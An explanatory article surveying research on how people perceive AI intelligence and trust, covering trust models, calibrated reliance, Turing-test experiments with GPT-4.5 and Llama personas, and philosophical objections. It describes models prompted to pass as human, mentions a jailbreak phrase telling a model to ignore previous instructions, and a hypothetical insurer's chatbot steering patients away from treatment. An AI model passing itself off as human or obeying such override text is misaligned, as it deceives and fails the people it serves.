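# How people judge the intelligence of AI systems and come to trust or mistrust them

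## What intelligence, trust and reliance mean when the other party is a machine

People who use an artificial intelligence (AI) system judge what it can do, and that judgment affects how much they rely on it. Psychologists, economists and researchers in human-computer interaction (the study of how people use computers) investigate both the judgment and the reliance. They take much of their vocabulary from older research on trust between people at work and on how pilots and plant operators use automatic controls.

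A language model learns from large amounts of text and produces text in reply. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out actions in several steps, for example on a computer, rather than only answering. Autonomy is the degree to which a system acts without a person instructing it or approving each step. An agent that picks a train and pays for the ticket while its user is asleep has much more autonomy than a chatbot that answers a question about train times.

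### Ability and perceived intelligence

Perceived intelligence is how capable of reasoning, planning and knowing an observer thinks a system is, regardless of its actual ability. Tests can measure actual ability, at least roughly and task by task. Researchers distinguish perceived intelligence from the attribution of experience, the belief that a system can feel fear or pleasure, because a person may hold either view without the other.

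People's impressions of an AI system can change a good deal while its ability hardly changes. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, describes the release of ChatGPT as such a case. The underlying model, GPT-3.5, was in his account no major advance in raw capability over earlier language models, but OpenAI had tuned it for conversation and opened it to the public, so people with no technical training could talk to it. Shevlin attributes much of the later growth in users' belief that chatbots have minds to design choices like these, and only part of it to better models. He did not measure how intelligent people thought ChatGPT was, so the case is only suggestive.

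### From trustworthiness to reliance

Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, draw the same distinction between actual trustworthiness, the qualities that would justify trust, and perceived trustworthiness, the qualities people think they see. Their review of the psychological research identifies six principles. People base their trust on what they see of a system; trustworthiness, trust and trusting behaviour are different things; trust concerns morality as well as performance; it varies between systems; it varies between people; and people's own interests affect it. The first principle means that engineers can build a reliable system but cannot program anyone's trust in it. For instance, the evidence is mixed on whether people trust a system more when they can inspect how it works.

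People also disagree about what makes an AI system actually trustworthy. Under the European Commission's guidelines, trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust. But *The epistemologies of trust* (2026), which came out of discussions at George Washington University, finds no widespread agreement on what the term means and attributes this to conflicting worldviews.

Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a system when the outcome is uncertain and they could be harmed. Reliance is what the person then does, such as taking the system's advice or handing it the task. In the textbook account, a system's actual trustworthiness affects how trustworthy people think it is, which affects how much they trust it and, in turn, how much they rely on it.

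Most of this scheme goes back to a model of trust between colleagues. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other will do something that matters, and regardless of whether one can monitor or control them. Three perceptions of the other party feed this willingness:

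- Ability is skill within some domain. A colleague may earn trust with technical analysis and none with an important customer.
- Benevolence is the extent to which the other party wants to do the trusting person good, profit aside.
- Integrity is adherence to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable.

People also differ in their general propensity to trust, which counts for most when they know nothing yet about the other party.

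Mayer and colleagues then distinguished trust, which is a willingness to take a risk, from the act of taking it. A manager who is willing to hand a major account to a subordinate takes a risk only when they hand it over. They proposed that people compare their trust with the risk they perceive and go ahead only if the trust is greater, and that the outcome then changes their view of the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity. People can also cooperate without trust. An employee may work smoothly with a colleague they distrust because a powerful manager would punish unfair treatment, or because there is nobody else to work with. Predictability isn't enough for trust either, since employees who can predict that their boss will punish whoever brings bad news won't want to bring him any.

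Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) applied these ideas to machines. It defined trust as the attitude that an agent, which may be a person or an automatic system, "will help achieve an individual's goals" in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. It replaced ability, integrity and benevolence with performance (what the automation does, and how reliably), process (how it works, and whether its algorithms suit the situation) and purpose (why its designers built it, and whether the present use fits that intention). Lee and See thus look for the machine's equivalent of benevolence in its designers' intentions, whereas a mentor's good will is the mentor's own.

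They also insisted on separating trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour, because factors other than trust affect whether people rely on a machine. An operator may trust an automatic controller and still leave it off because there is no time to engage it or engaging it takes more effort than it saves. A researcher who counts how often people follow a machine's advice has therefore measured reliance, and needs further evidence to conclude that they trust the machine.

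### Where the chain breaks: medical advice from a chatbot

People may undervalue a chatbot's medical advice even when it is sound. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had 300 people without medical expertise evaluate answers to medical questions. Doctors on an online healthcare platform had written some of the answers, and a language model had generated the others, which physicians had sorted by accuracy. One test randomly labeled the answers as coming from an AI system, a doctor, or a doctor with AI assistance. According to *Patients trust AI's medical advice over doctors*, a news report on the study, participants rated accurate AI answers as significantly more trustworthy when the label credited a doctor. The label changed how trustworthy the answers seemed without changing how trustworthy they were, though rating an answer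 lower is milder than rejecting it.

More strikingly, participants also erred in the opposite direction, rating the model's inaccurate answers about as highly as the doctors' answers and finding them valid, trustworthy and complete. They also said they were likely to follow these inaccurate answers, including advice that could have harmed them or sent them to seek care they did not need. A lay reader usually cannot check the medicine and must judge the answer by how it reads. Shekar and colleagues recorded what people said they would do, which shows intention rather than actual reliance.

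Some people distrust a chatbot and do what it suggests anyway. The best evidence for this concerns moral rather than medical advice. Everett and colleagues cite a cross-cultural study, still a preprint, in which people reported trusting AI moral advisers less than human ones but shifted their judgements by similar amounts after hearing from either. The older model of trust at work suggests one way this could happen in medicine. A patient with a fever at three in the morning, and no appointment for two weeks, may think poorly of chatbots but follow the advice because no other is available. Heavy use of a system is therefore weak evidence that the public trusts it. Everett and colleagues also point to studies in which people said they trusted a system but did not use it.

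### Performance trust and moral trust

A patient might fear more than a chatbot's errors. If an insurance company runs a chatbot that makes excellent diagnoses but steers people away from expensive treatment, a patient could reasonably have high performance trust (trust that the system will do the task well) but low moral trust (trust that it will act honestly and without doing harm). Moral trust requires only that people evaluate the machine as though it could be ethical or sincere, whether or not it has a conscience. Sincerity has become an issue now that chatbots have a reputation for "lying" when they produce false statements.

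Whether performance or morality is the stronger indicator of overall trust depends on the system. In another preprint that Everett and colleagues cite, covering 20 AI systems, it was performance for systems such as Google Maps and morality for systems such as autonomous killer drones. Making such a drone more accurate might therefore do little to increase trust in it.

Common questionnaires don't clearly separate judgments of a system's competence from judgments of its integrity. A widely used scale of trust in automation puts "The system is reliable" and "The system has integrity" in a single set of items with no subscales, so someone who thinks the system is competent but dishonest could get the same middling total as someone who thinks it is honest but useless. Other scales cover only performance. Two studies may therefore both report a rise in "trust" but have measured different things.

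Low moral trust may also be correct. In *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025) argue that people have reason to distrust a system when the social setting gives them good grounds to think someone is using it against their interests. Improving the system's design alone would not remove those grounds. In the insurance case, the problem lies with the company, so a more accurate chatbot would not fix it.

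### Calibrated trust, over-reliance and under-reliance

Everett and colleagues warn researchers against assuming that more trust is better. The usual goal is calibrated trust, which matches how reliable the system is on the task at hand. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's reliability overtrust and trust that falls short of it distrust, and they give examples of both. Pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted their autopilot and did not take manual control even as it crashed the plane. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. By contrast, operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit.

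Those are mismatches of attitude, and the corresponding terms for behaviour are over-reliance, which means following a system when it is wrong, and under-reliance, which means ignoring it when it is right. A user can do both even if their trust matches the system's average accuracy. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 medical questions and gets 90 right. A user who always follows it over-relies 10 times, and one who never follows it under-relies 90 times. Suppose also that it gets 78 of 80 questions about common complaints right, but only 12 of 20 about drug interactions. A user who believes it is right nine times in ten is correct about the average, but too wary about common complaints and far too confident about drug interactions. A user who follows it on common complaints and asks a pharmacist about drug interactions follows only 2 wrong answers.

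Lee and See use two terms, resolution and specificity, to describe how discerning a user's trust is. Resolution is how finely that trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Specificity is how closely it is tied to a particular function or moment rather than to the system as a whole.

General questions about "trust in AI" miss differences between uses of AI and between people. Everett and colleagues cite a global survey of 48,340 people in which almost half were willing to trust AI overall, but respondents trusted AI in healthcare more than generative AI or AI for managing staff. Everett and colleagues also cite a systematic review that puts average trust, on a scale from 0 to 100, at 47.39 in Spain and 79.80 in Malaysia, though some of that gap may reflect differences in how people in each country answer questionnaires.

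People may also rely on a system for reasons unrelated to its quality. In one experiment, participants were more likely to cheat in a die-rolling task when they could delegate the decision to an opaque algorithm. They may have valued the system because it gave them cover, and knowing more about its accuracy would not correct that kind of reliance.

### Can anyone trust a machine?

Some philosophers think it makes no sense to speak of trusting AI. Thomas Metzinger, who sat on the expert group behind the European guidelines, called trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", and *Keep Trusting* reports the charge that the notion is a categorical mistake. The argument rests on the difference between trust and reliance. People rely on a chair to hold them, but when they trust a friend, they count on the friend's good will or sense of being bound by a promise. On this view, an AI system has no good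 will and cannot make commitments, so people can only rely on it, however good its safety record.

Mayer and colleagues made a similar distinction. They wrote that a farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain but does not trust the weather, because there is no other party to be vulnerable to. Their definition applies where the trusting person perceives the other party "to act and react with volition". A user who perceives a will behind a chatbot's replies therefore meets this condition, whether or not there is one.

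Everett and colleagues reply that even if the philosophers are right, people may still treat AI systems as parties that can be trusted, and that the evidence suggests they do. People apply social rules to computers, and in virtual reality they conform to the moral judgements of AI avatars much as they do to those of other humans. In a preprint that shares two authors with the review, participants thought it made sense to speak of trusting an AI system, but not of trusting the moon or the number five.

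That contrast is an easy test to pass, since neither the moon nor the number five does a job for anybody. People also say that they trust their car, and may mean only that it starts in the morning. The avatar result is harder to explain away as loose use of the word. Neither finding addresses the philosophers' claim about what trust ought to mean. *Making Trust Safe for AI?* treats that question as a problem of conceptual engineering, which involves deciding what purpose the concept should serve and whether it could still serve that purpose if people stretched it to cover machines.

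The objectors also have a practical worry that talk of trustworthy machines moves responsibility away from the people who build and deploy them. Everett and colleagues take this seriously, citing a simulated drone-strike task in which people felt less responsible for their decisions when they had AI assistance, and simulated flights in which people made more errors with automated recommendations than without. These experiments are evidence that people hand some of their responsibility to machines. But they varied whether a machine gave advice, not the words used to describe it, so it is still a conjecture that the word "trust" makes people more willing to hand over responsibility.

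## The Turing test: judging a machine by whether it passes for human

The British mathematician Alan Turing made the best-known proposal for judging a machine by its conversation. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he dismissed the question of whether machines can think as too vague to discuss and replaced it with a game. He argued that if people cannot tell a machine from a human by questioning both in writing, they have no grounds for calling only the human intelligent.

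### How the test works

In the standard version, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with two witnesses, a human and a machine, without seeing or hearing either. The interrogator may ask about anything, and Turing imagined requests for poetry, sums and chess moves. Each witness tries to convince the interrogator that it is the human, and when time is up the interrogator decides which one is. Nobody marks the answers for correctness, so a wrong answer helps the machine if it is the kind of mistake a person would make.

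Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes. He did not set this as a pass mark, but some later writers turned it into a rule that a machine passes if it fools interrogators 30% of the time. Pantsar (2025), in *Intelligence is not deception*, recalls that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman reached 33% in 2014 and that AI researchers were mostly unimpressed. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, use a stricter mark of 50%, the rate at which interrogators would mistake the machine for the human if they were guessing.

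A simpler version has only one witness, and the interrogator decides whether it is human. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) found that people took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time in five-minute conversations with a single witness. In this version, a machine scores well if the interrogator tends to call everyone human. In the three-party version, the interrogator talks to a person and a machine and has to choose which is human. Interrogators in earlier three-party tests correctly identified older language models more than 90% of the time.

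### Jones and Bergen's experiments

Jones and Bergen ran the three-party test with 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. Interrogators saw both conversations on a split screen and had up to five minutes before they decided which witness was human, rated their confidence and gave their reasons. A typical conversation had eight messages and lasted just over four minutes.

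The machine was either a language model (OpenAI's GPT-4.5 or GPT-4o, or Meta's Llama-3.1-405B) or ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple hand-written rules. The study included ELIZA to check that the interrogators were paying attention, because a machine passes if they do no better than chance, which would also happen if they clicked at random. They correctly picked the human over ELIZA 77% of the time, so most were evidently paying attention.

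The table gives the share of games in which interrogators chose the machine as the human. "Persona" means the model had instructions to play a particular character.

| Machine | Students, 5 min | Prolific, 5 min | Both groups, 5 min | Prolific, 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | – |
| GPT-5, persona | – | – | – | 59% |
| Llama-3.1-405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 56% |
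| Llama-3.1-405B, no persona | 26% | 47% | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% | 21% | – |

With the persona, both groups picked GPT-4.5 as the human over the real person far more often than chance would explain. The evidence for Llama is weaker. The students picked it in 49 of 108 games, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 36% to 55%. Jones and Bergen count this as a pass because they could not show that the students did better than chance at identifying the human. Without the persona, both models also passed by this standard with the Prolific group but failed with the students.

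These five-minute results first appeared in a 2025 preprint. The version published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May 2026 adds a third study, which addresses the complaint that five minutes is too short. Another 205 people from Prolific played 396 games of 15 minutes, with a median of 22 messages per game. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so GPT-5 took its place. Interrogators had little trouble identifying ELIZA, but they still did no better than chance against GPT-5 or Llama. They judged GPT-5 to be human more often than the human witnesses, though the difference was only marginally significant.

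### Why the persona mattered

Even without the persona, the instructions told the model that it was taking a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human. They also included the rules of the game and some recent news. The persona instructions also asked the model to act as a young, rather introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. With the persona, GPT-4.5's score rose from 36% to 73%. GPT-4o never had the persona in these studies, so the gap between its 21% and GPT-4.5's 73% reflects the instructions as well as the model.

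A language model's usual way of replying tends to reveal that it is a machine. *Evaluation of the Hierarchical Correspondence*, a review that compares brains with artificial neural networks, notes that ChatGPT may not seem human because it replies too quickly and makes too few spelling mistakes. Jones and Bergen addressed the speed by delaying every machine's messages according to their length, and the persona addressed the style. In *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, a UC San Diego news release on the study, Bergen explains that the models won by making humanlike mistakes rather than by displaying knowledge.

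In the published version, Jones and Bergen argue that a machine that needs this much help still passes, because every AI system depends on instructions that somebody wrote, and developers could train the same behaviour into a model without a prompt. But they accept that the models could not easily work out how to seem human on their own. They had also chosen the persona and the two models because these did best in a trial of five prompts and seven models. The 73% therefore shows what a model can do with a well-chosen prompt for seeming human, which most chatbots that people meet do not have.

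The persona comparison is an experimental counterpart to Shevlin's example of ChatGPT's release, because GPT-4.5 was the same model with and without the persona. The persona changed how human the model seemed, but nobody asked the interrogators how intelligent they thought it was.

### What interrogators asked and what they noticed

Turing expected interrogators to test the intellect, but most of these preferred to chat. In 61% of the five-minute games they made small talk, for instance by asking what the witness did for a living. In 50% they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences, and in 19% they asked outright whether the witness was human. They tested awareness of the immediate situation, such as the weather or the look of the game screen, in 13% of games, and knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. (Many games fell into more than one category.)

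Interrogators gave similar reasons. The most common concerned the witness's language (27%), such as a typo or a more "human" choice of words, and the flow of the conversation (23%), such as a witness who kept avoiding questions. Interrogators cited knowledge and reasoning much less often. Some could say only that one witness felt right.

The popular questions did little to help interrogators tell people from machines. Asking about human experiences was among the least effective strategies, perhaps because models learn from text full of people describing what it is like to be in love or to feel the wind on their face. Asking about the weather did little good either. Interrogators were most accurate when they typed something bizarre, such as random letters, or tried a jailbreak, a message meant to override a model's instructions, for example by telling it to ignore all previous ones. Few tried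 either, and those who did may have been better interrogators to begin with, so nobody yet knows whether teaching people these tricks would help.

Interrogators judged most accurately when they relied on how directly a witness handled questions and whether the witness lacked knowledge. One interrogator chose as the human a witness who didn't know "something that any AI should know". To pass, a model therefore has to appear less knowledgeable than it is.

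The students were more accurate than the Prolific group, and the published version compares the two groups' questions to find out why. Students asked more about logic and mathematics, while the Prolific group asked more about emotions and more often tried to get the witness to say something taboo. But the students did better with nearly every type of question, so their choice of questions can't be the whole explanation. Questioning fellow students may also have helped, because they could ask about the latest slang or where to have lunch on campus. Age, knowledge of language models and frequent use of chatbots made no consistent difference to accuracy.

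### Does the test reward deception?

Jones told UC San Diego that the test is "a game about lying for the models". Pantsar asks why anyone should connect lying with intelligence. Many birds pretend to be injured to distract predators, and biologists usually attribute this to instinct. An intelligent machine might also be bad at pretending to be a person. A disguise can help even a weak program seem human. The developers of one such program, Eugene Goostman, presented it as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy with a pet guinea pig, so judges could blame its odd answers on his age and his English.

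One reply goes back to Turing's original paper, which begins with a game in which a man pretends to be a woman and then puts a machine in the man's place. On the philosopher Susan Sterrett's reading, the man and the machine both have to impersonate someone. This is fairer to the machine than a game in which the human can simply be honest, but it still tests how well the players deceive.

Jones and Bergen reply differently, arguing that superficial tricks cannot be enough to win because the machine must seem more human than a real person about half the time. They also suggest that the human witnesses might have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. This is hard to reconcile with their argument, because it would mean that GPT-4.5 owed at least its lead over the humans to the persona.

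Pantsar would rather change the test. In his community-based intelligence test, researchers introduce an AI system into an existing group, such as a community of mathematicians, as if it were a new human member. The system takes part in the group's work without the other members knowing that a test is under way. After enough exchanges, the researchers reveal the test and ask the members whether they had recognised the newcomer as a machine. Ideally, the system's developers would have built it to do mathematics much as people do because that is useful to mathematicians, without having the test in mind or trying to make the system pass for a mathematician.

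The advantage is that experts judge the system by its work in their own field. Pantsar admits that some deception remains, since the researchers hide that the newcomer is a machine, perhaps by giving it a human-sounding name. Members who have no reason to suspect a machine may also fail to notice one, so a pass could reflect their inattention. A system that produced flawless proofs in seconds might fail because its work was too good to seem human.

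### A lookup table and a man in a room

Some philosophers deny that conversing perfectly would make a machine intelligent. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block imagined a machine whose programmers had stored every sensible conversation of a given length. Whatever the interrogator types, the machine looks up a stored conversation that begins the same way and sends the next line. It would pass the test, but its replies would reflect only its programmers' intelligence.

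Nobody could build the lookup table Block describes. In an eight-message conversation, the interrogator sends about four messages. If each could be any of a million sensible ones, the table would need 10^24 branches, which is over two trillion times the number of adjustable values in Llama-3.1-405B (405 billion). Llama therefore cannot be working from such a table. Block could accept this, since his argument about what behaviour proves only requires the machine to be possible in principle. If a real machine passes the test, that is still good evidence that it works out its replies in some way, though this may or may not amount to thinking.

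John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) argues that passing for human does not show that a machine understands, because handling symbols is not the same as understanding them. Searle imagines himself locked in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, which he can't read. He uses the rules to match the shapes of the characters and passes back Chinese answers so good that the people outside think he knows the language. He understands no Chinese, and he argues that a computer running a program is in the same position.

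The best-known reply is that the man is only part of a system, and the whole system, rule book included, understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and still not understand a word. His critics say this begs the question, because the system he is running might understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Pantsar sees the argument's lasting influence as a sign of "meat chauvinism", the dogma that only biological systems can be intelligent. Such a bias may explain why some people find the argument attractive, but it doesn't show that any step in it is wrong.

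In *Has AI Succeeded?*, Rapaport (2026) defends Turing while allowing that language models may not be intelligent. In his view, the test records how a judge responds to a system's output, regardless of what happens inside the system. People judge one another the same way, without inspecting neurons. He compares the test to a television cooking competition, in which the winner is the chef whose dish those particular judges preferred and may not be the best chef. He also describes a user who talked to ELIZA in character as Hamlet. The program happened to repeat an earlier remark at an apt moment, and the user saw the play in a new way, which reveals more about the user than about ELIZA.

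This defence avoids Block's and Searle's objections by giving up the claim they attack. If the lookup table passed, the verdict would still accurately record what the judge thought. But the result depends heavily on who the judge is. Rapaport distinguishes credulous judges, who chat with a system and take its replies at face value, from incredulous ones, who probe it for missing features of intelligence. He thinks language models have won over only the credulous. Turing wanted average interrogators, and in 1952 he suggested a jury with no expertise in machines. Jones and Bergen did not recruit experts, so how well experts would do is still unknown.

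### What a pass shows

A model that passes in these experiments can hold a typed conversation for five or 15 minutes in a way that fits ordinary people's idea of a person, if someone tells it what kind of person to be. A fraudster could already use this ability. Passing is poor evidence of reasoning ability, because ELIZA, which has none, scored about as well as GPT-4o.

Some interrogators who chose ELIZA as the human thought it was too sarcastic or too rude to be an AI system. They were comparing the witnesses with their idea of a machine as well as their idea of a person. Jones and Bergen use this to explain how a model can be chosen over a real person. It only has to match the interrogator's idea of a human better than the real person does, or seem less like the interrogator's idea of an AI system.

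The interrogators' reasons are evidence against Rapaport's view that a pass is a sign that the judge considers the machine intelligent. An interrogator may decide that a witness is the machine because it seems brilliant. The test measures perceived humanness, which can fall as perceived intelligence rises. The cues that interrogators rely on may also change. If people get used to chatbots that make typos and use slang, they will stop treating a typo as a sign of a human, and a model that passes today could later fail with no change in its ability.

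## The criteria researchers and the public apply

Few researchers accept the Turing test as a measure of intelligence. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen et al., 2025) reports a survey that asked 303 researchers which tests measure intelligence. None of the listed tests, which included the Turing test, IQ tests and professional exams, had majority support, and 62% of the researchers said that no adequate test exists. They agreed far more about what such a test should assess.

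### What researchers mean by intelligence

Højer and colleagues ran their survey online between November 2024 and January 2025, recruiting through academic mailing lists, LinkedIn and Bluesky. Most respondents worked in universities, many of them in machine learning, neuroscience or natural language processing (the branch of computer science that deals with human language). The team drew up ten criteria from a collection of 72 published definitions of intelligence and gave each a one-line explanation. Respondents ticked the criteria relevant to their own use of the word, and then those they thought current systems based on language models lacked.

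| Criterion | Relevant to intelligence | Lacking in current systems |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | 86% | 54% |
| Adaptability | 83% | 55% |
| Reasoning | 83% | 59% |
| Knowledge acquisition | 79% | 44% |
| Problem solving | 74% | 32% |
| Planning | 70% | 58% |
| Perception | 63% | 47% |
| Goal achievement | 55% | 32% |
| Interaction with an environment | 45% | 43% |
| Embodiment | 23% | 53% |

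The team explained generalization as handling new types of data and situations, adaptability as making sense of new environments or handling novel tasks, and reasoning as logical inference. The first two are hard to tell apart, and people who ticked one tended to tick the other (their correlation of 0.45 was the highest of any pair). The agreement is therefore about two abilities, coping with the unfamiliar and drawing sound conclusions. Fewer people ticked "problem solving", which meant solving problems in a familiar domain.

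29% agreed that current AI systems were intelligent, and about 40% thought that future systems built on similar technology would be. Respondents also marked which living things and machines on a list they considered intelligent. Nearly everyone marked humans. Cats and ants got more votes than any machine, and chatbots based on language models came between ants and amoebas. AI agents got slightly fewer votes than chatbots, although the two run on the same kind of model.

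In the right-hand column of the table, an unticked box may mean only that the respondent was unsure. For example, 47% of respondents did not tick embodiment as something ChatGPT lacks, even though it has no body.

The criteria respondents selected hardly depended on their field, job or career stage, but their opinions on whether current AI systems were intelligent did. About 77% of senior researchers said the systems were not intelligent, while 56% of students said they were. In computational linguistics, 86% said they were not, compared with about 55% in cognitive science. Human-computer interaction was the only field where a majority considered them intelligent, and it had eight respondents. The 16% of respondents who aimed to build intelligent technology were more likely than others to call existing systems intelligent, while those who study or criticise technology's place in society were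 more likely to strongly disagree that they were.

Since people with different research goals chose similar criteria, they must have disagreed about whether machines meet them, or understood them differently. "Logical inference" can be understood in many ways, and Højer and colleagues concede that respondents may not have shared a definition. Research goals could also be either a cause or a result of people's views. People who think the technology is close to intelligent may choose to work on it, or people who work on it may come to think well of it.

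The respondents were volunteers, mostly from Western universities. Another 86 people started the survey but didn't finish it, and many left just after the questions about their background. Højer and colleagues take this as a sign that even interested researchers find it hard to define intelligence, though boredom could also explain it. The answers also concern the systems of early 2025, so the 29% is a poor guide to what researchers think of those of 2026.

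### Definitions of AI and pictures of a clever person

Respondents in the survey may have agreed partly because they were given a ready-made list, since authors who define AI in their own words agree much less. *Hey Alexa, why are you called intelligent?* (2023) sorted the criteria in 45 published definitions of AI into five dimensions: learning ability, human likeness, state of "mind", complexity of the problem and success. It found no consensus on which dimensions mattered or what would satisfy them. Some definitions require a machine that thinks as people do, while others require only a system that perceives its surroundings and takes the actions most likely to succeed. The content of the definitions differed by kind of publication, but not detectably by the author's country, field or gender, so authors may partly be fitting their definitions to their readers.

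Most people have an idea of what a clever person is like, even if they never write a definition. In *People's Conceptions of Intelligence* (1980), Sternberg reports that his team asked people in a college library, outside a supermarket and at a railway station to list behaviours typical of intelligence or of its absence. Experts and lay people then rated the behaviours. The lay ratings fell into three groups: practical problem-solving (such as reasoning logically), verbal ability (such as conversing well) and social competence (such as admitting mistakes). The experts' ratings were similar.

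Sternberg (1985), in *Implicit Theories of Intelligence, Creativity, and Wisdom*, tested whether people use their picture of an intelligent person to judge others. He had 40 adults rate the intelligence of invented people from short letters of recommendation. One of these people, Gerald, was good at solving problems and could grasp complex situations. Sternberg predicted each rating by averaging how typical of intelligence a separate group had found the behaviours in the letter. His predictions correlated with the actual ratings at 0.89, which suggests that people judge intelligence largely by resemblance to an ideal.

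Neither study included questions about machines, and an ideal based on people may only partly fit a machine. A language model can converse on almost any topic and has a good vocabulary, two of the behaviours on Sternberg's list. But a chatbot that confidently invents facts does badly on another, knowing one's own limitations.

### Problems worth solving

Sternberg also surveyed professors about the ideally intelligent person in their own field. Philosophers stressed the ability to follow complex arguments and find counterexamples, physicists stressed precise mathematical thinking, and art professors stressed knowledge and the ability to see analogies. Each group seems to have valued what its own work demands, though the question made some difference of this kind almost inevitable.

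In *Street Smarts*, Curry (2021) offers a general theory that would explain such differences. Curry argues that calling someone intelligent means claiming that they are comparatively good at solving intellectual problems that the speaker thinks are worth solving. One of Curry's main examples comes from Usenge in Kenya, where more than 95% of children had illnesses carried by parasites and used herbal medicines to treat themselves and others. Sternberg and Elena Grigorenko found that children who knew more about the remedies tended to do worse on an English vocabulary test. Many families there placed little value on Western schooling, and some people refused to take bookish children as apprentices.

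Curry imagines a child from Usenge whom an American teacher finds unintelligent and an uncle finds clever, and argues that neither adult is wrong. The child has the same abilities whoever judges her, but whether they count as intelligence depends on which problems the judge cares about.

Curry writes about people, but the theory also explains why people often disagree about machines: they try the same system on different problems. A programmer may call a chatbot brilliant because it fixes code, while a plumber calls it stupid because it can't find a leak. They may also be comparing it with different things, since a command of language that is ordinary in a person is remarkable in a computer program. One respondent to Højer and colleagues refused to draw a line between intelligent and unintelligent systems, but still thought that language models were more knowledgeable and better at language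 than any earlier system.

The survey fits the theory less well, because enthusiasts and sceptics ticked much the same criteria. Curry could reply that the two groups had different problems in mind when they ticked "reasoning", but Højer and colleagues did not collect the answers that would settle this.

A harder case is Searle's man in the room, who gives perfect answers in Chinese although, in Searle's view, nothing in the room understands them. According to Curry, people who call someone smart are not speculating about the mechanisms in that person's head. That is plausible for a neighbour, since nobody doubts that one who answers well has understood the question, but people do wonder whether a machine has. In the survey, 57% of researchers counted language understanding as relevant to intelligence and 35% counted consciousness, each using their own sense of the term.

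Curry allows for what he calls thick models of intelligence, which include true beliefs or good character as well as quick thinking, so a sceptic's model might include understanding. But he insists that every such model is a model of how well someone solves problems. His theory does not account for a person who agrees that a machine solves every problem they care about but still refuses to call it intelligent. It covers disputes about what a machine can do and how valuable those abilities are, but not disputes about what happens inside the machine.

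### Thinking and feeling

Psychologists who study mind perception ask people which mental capacities they attribute to beings and things. Most start from a model by Gray and colleagues that has two dimensions. *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026) summarises these as "agency", the capacities to do things such as remember, plan and communicate, and "experience", the capacities to feel things such as pain, joy and hunger. Despite its name, agency mostly measures perceived intelligence, so people can rate a system high on it without thinking that it has intentions of its own.

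Researchers find the two dimensions using factor analysis, a statistical method that groups ratings that rise and fall together. Suppose people rate a stone and an adult human for hunger, fear, planning and memory. The stone scores low on all four and the adult scores high, so a single dimension, "amount of mind", describes the ratings. Now suppose they also rate a dog and a robot. The dog scores high on hunger and fear but low on planning and memory, and the robot does the opposite. Hunger still goes with fear, and planning with memory, but neither pair predicts the other, so the analysis needs two dimensions, which the researchers then name.

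The result therefore depends partly on what people rate. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) mentions rival models with one, three and five dimensions, although researchers have also found the original two dimensions in ratings of robots. In the psychologist Bertram Malle's three-dimensional model, social and moral capacities form a separate dimension, which would help describe a machine that people think is clever but unprincipled.

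People rate language models high on thinking and low on feeling. In *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, a conference poster by Stone (2025), 529 people rated ChatGPT below adults but above infants, animals and robots for thinking, and below everything except robots for experience. Whether a news story described the model in human or computational terms made no difference. In an earlier study cited in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, participants rated every AI system they saw below a frog for agency. The two studies covered different systems, so the contrast is weak evidence that opinions changed. Although Stone's participants gave ChatGPT low ratings for experience, 10% of people in another study believed that it was sentient.

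Stone's participants placed ChatGPT above animals for thinking, whereas the researchers in Højer and colleagues' survey placed chatbots below ants for intelligence. The different questions may explain much of this contrast. Stone recorded thinking and experience separately, but the researchers had to give a single judgment of intelligence, which about a third of them thought involved consciousness. They may also have placed ants higher because ants can find their way around the physical world, which chatbots encounter only through text.

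### Do the criteria move when machines meet them?

For *Reflection of Its Creators*, Jensen, Theofanos and colleagues (2024) interviewed 25 members of the American public and 20 AI experts. Both groups explained what AI is like by referring to "humanness", the traits they thought distinguish humans from other intelligent actors. Such criteria are unstable, because a trait stops distinguishing humans once a machine has it.

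Computer scientists have long complained that critics dismiss each new success in AI. In *Machines Who Think* (2004 edition), a history of the field, Pamela McCorduck describes how critics responded to successes, such as a program that played good draughts, by saying that the program wasn't really thinking. This is usually called the "AI effect", and *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a page of Aalto University course material, includes it among the challenges of defining AI.

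In experiments reported in *The AI Effect* (Santoro and Monin, 2023), people who had read about advances in AI rated distinctively human attributes as more essential to being human than other people did. This supports the complaint only indirectly, because someone can decide that humour matters more to being human without thinking machines any less clever.

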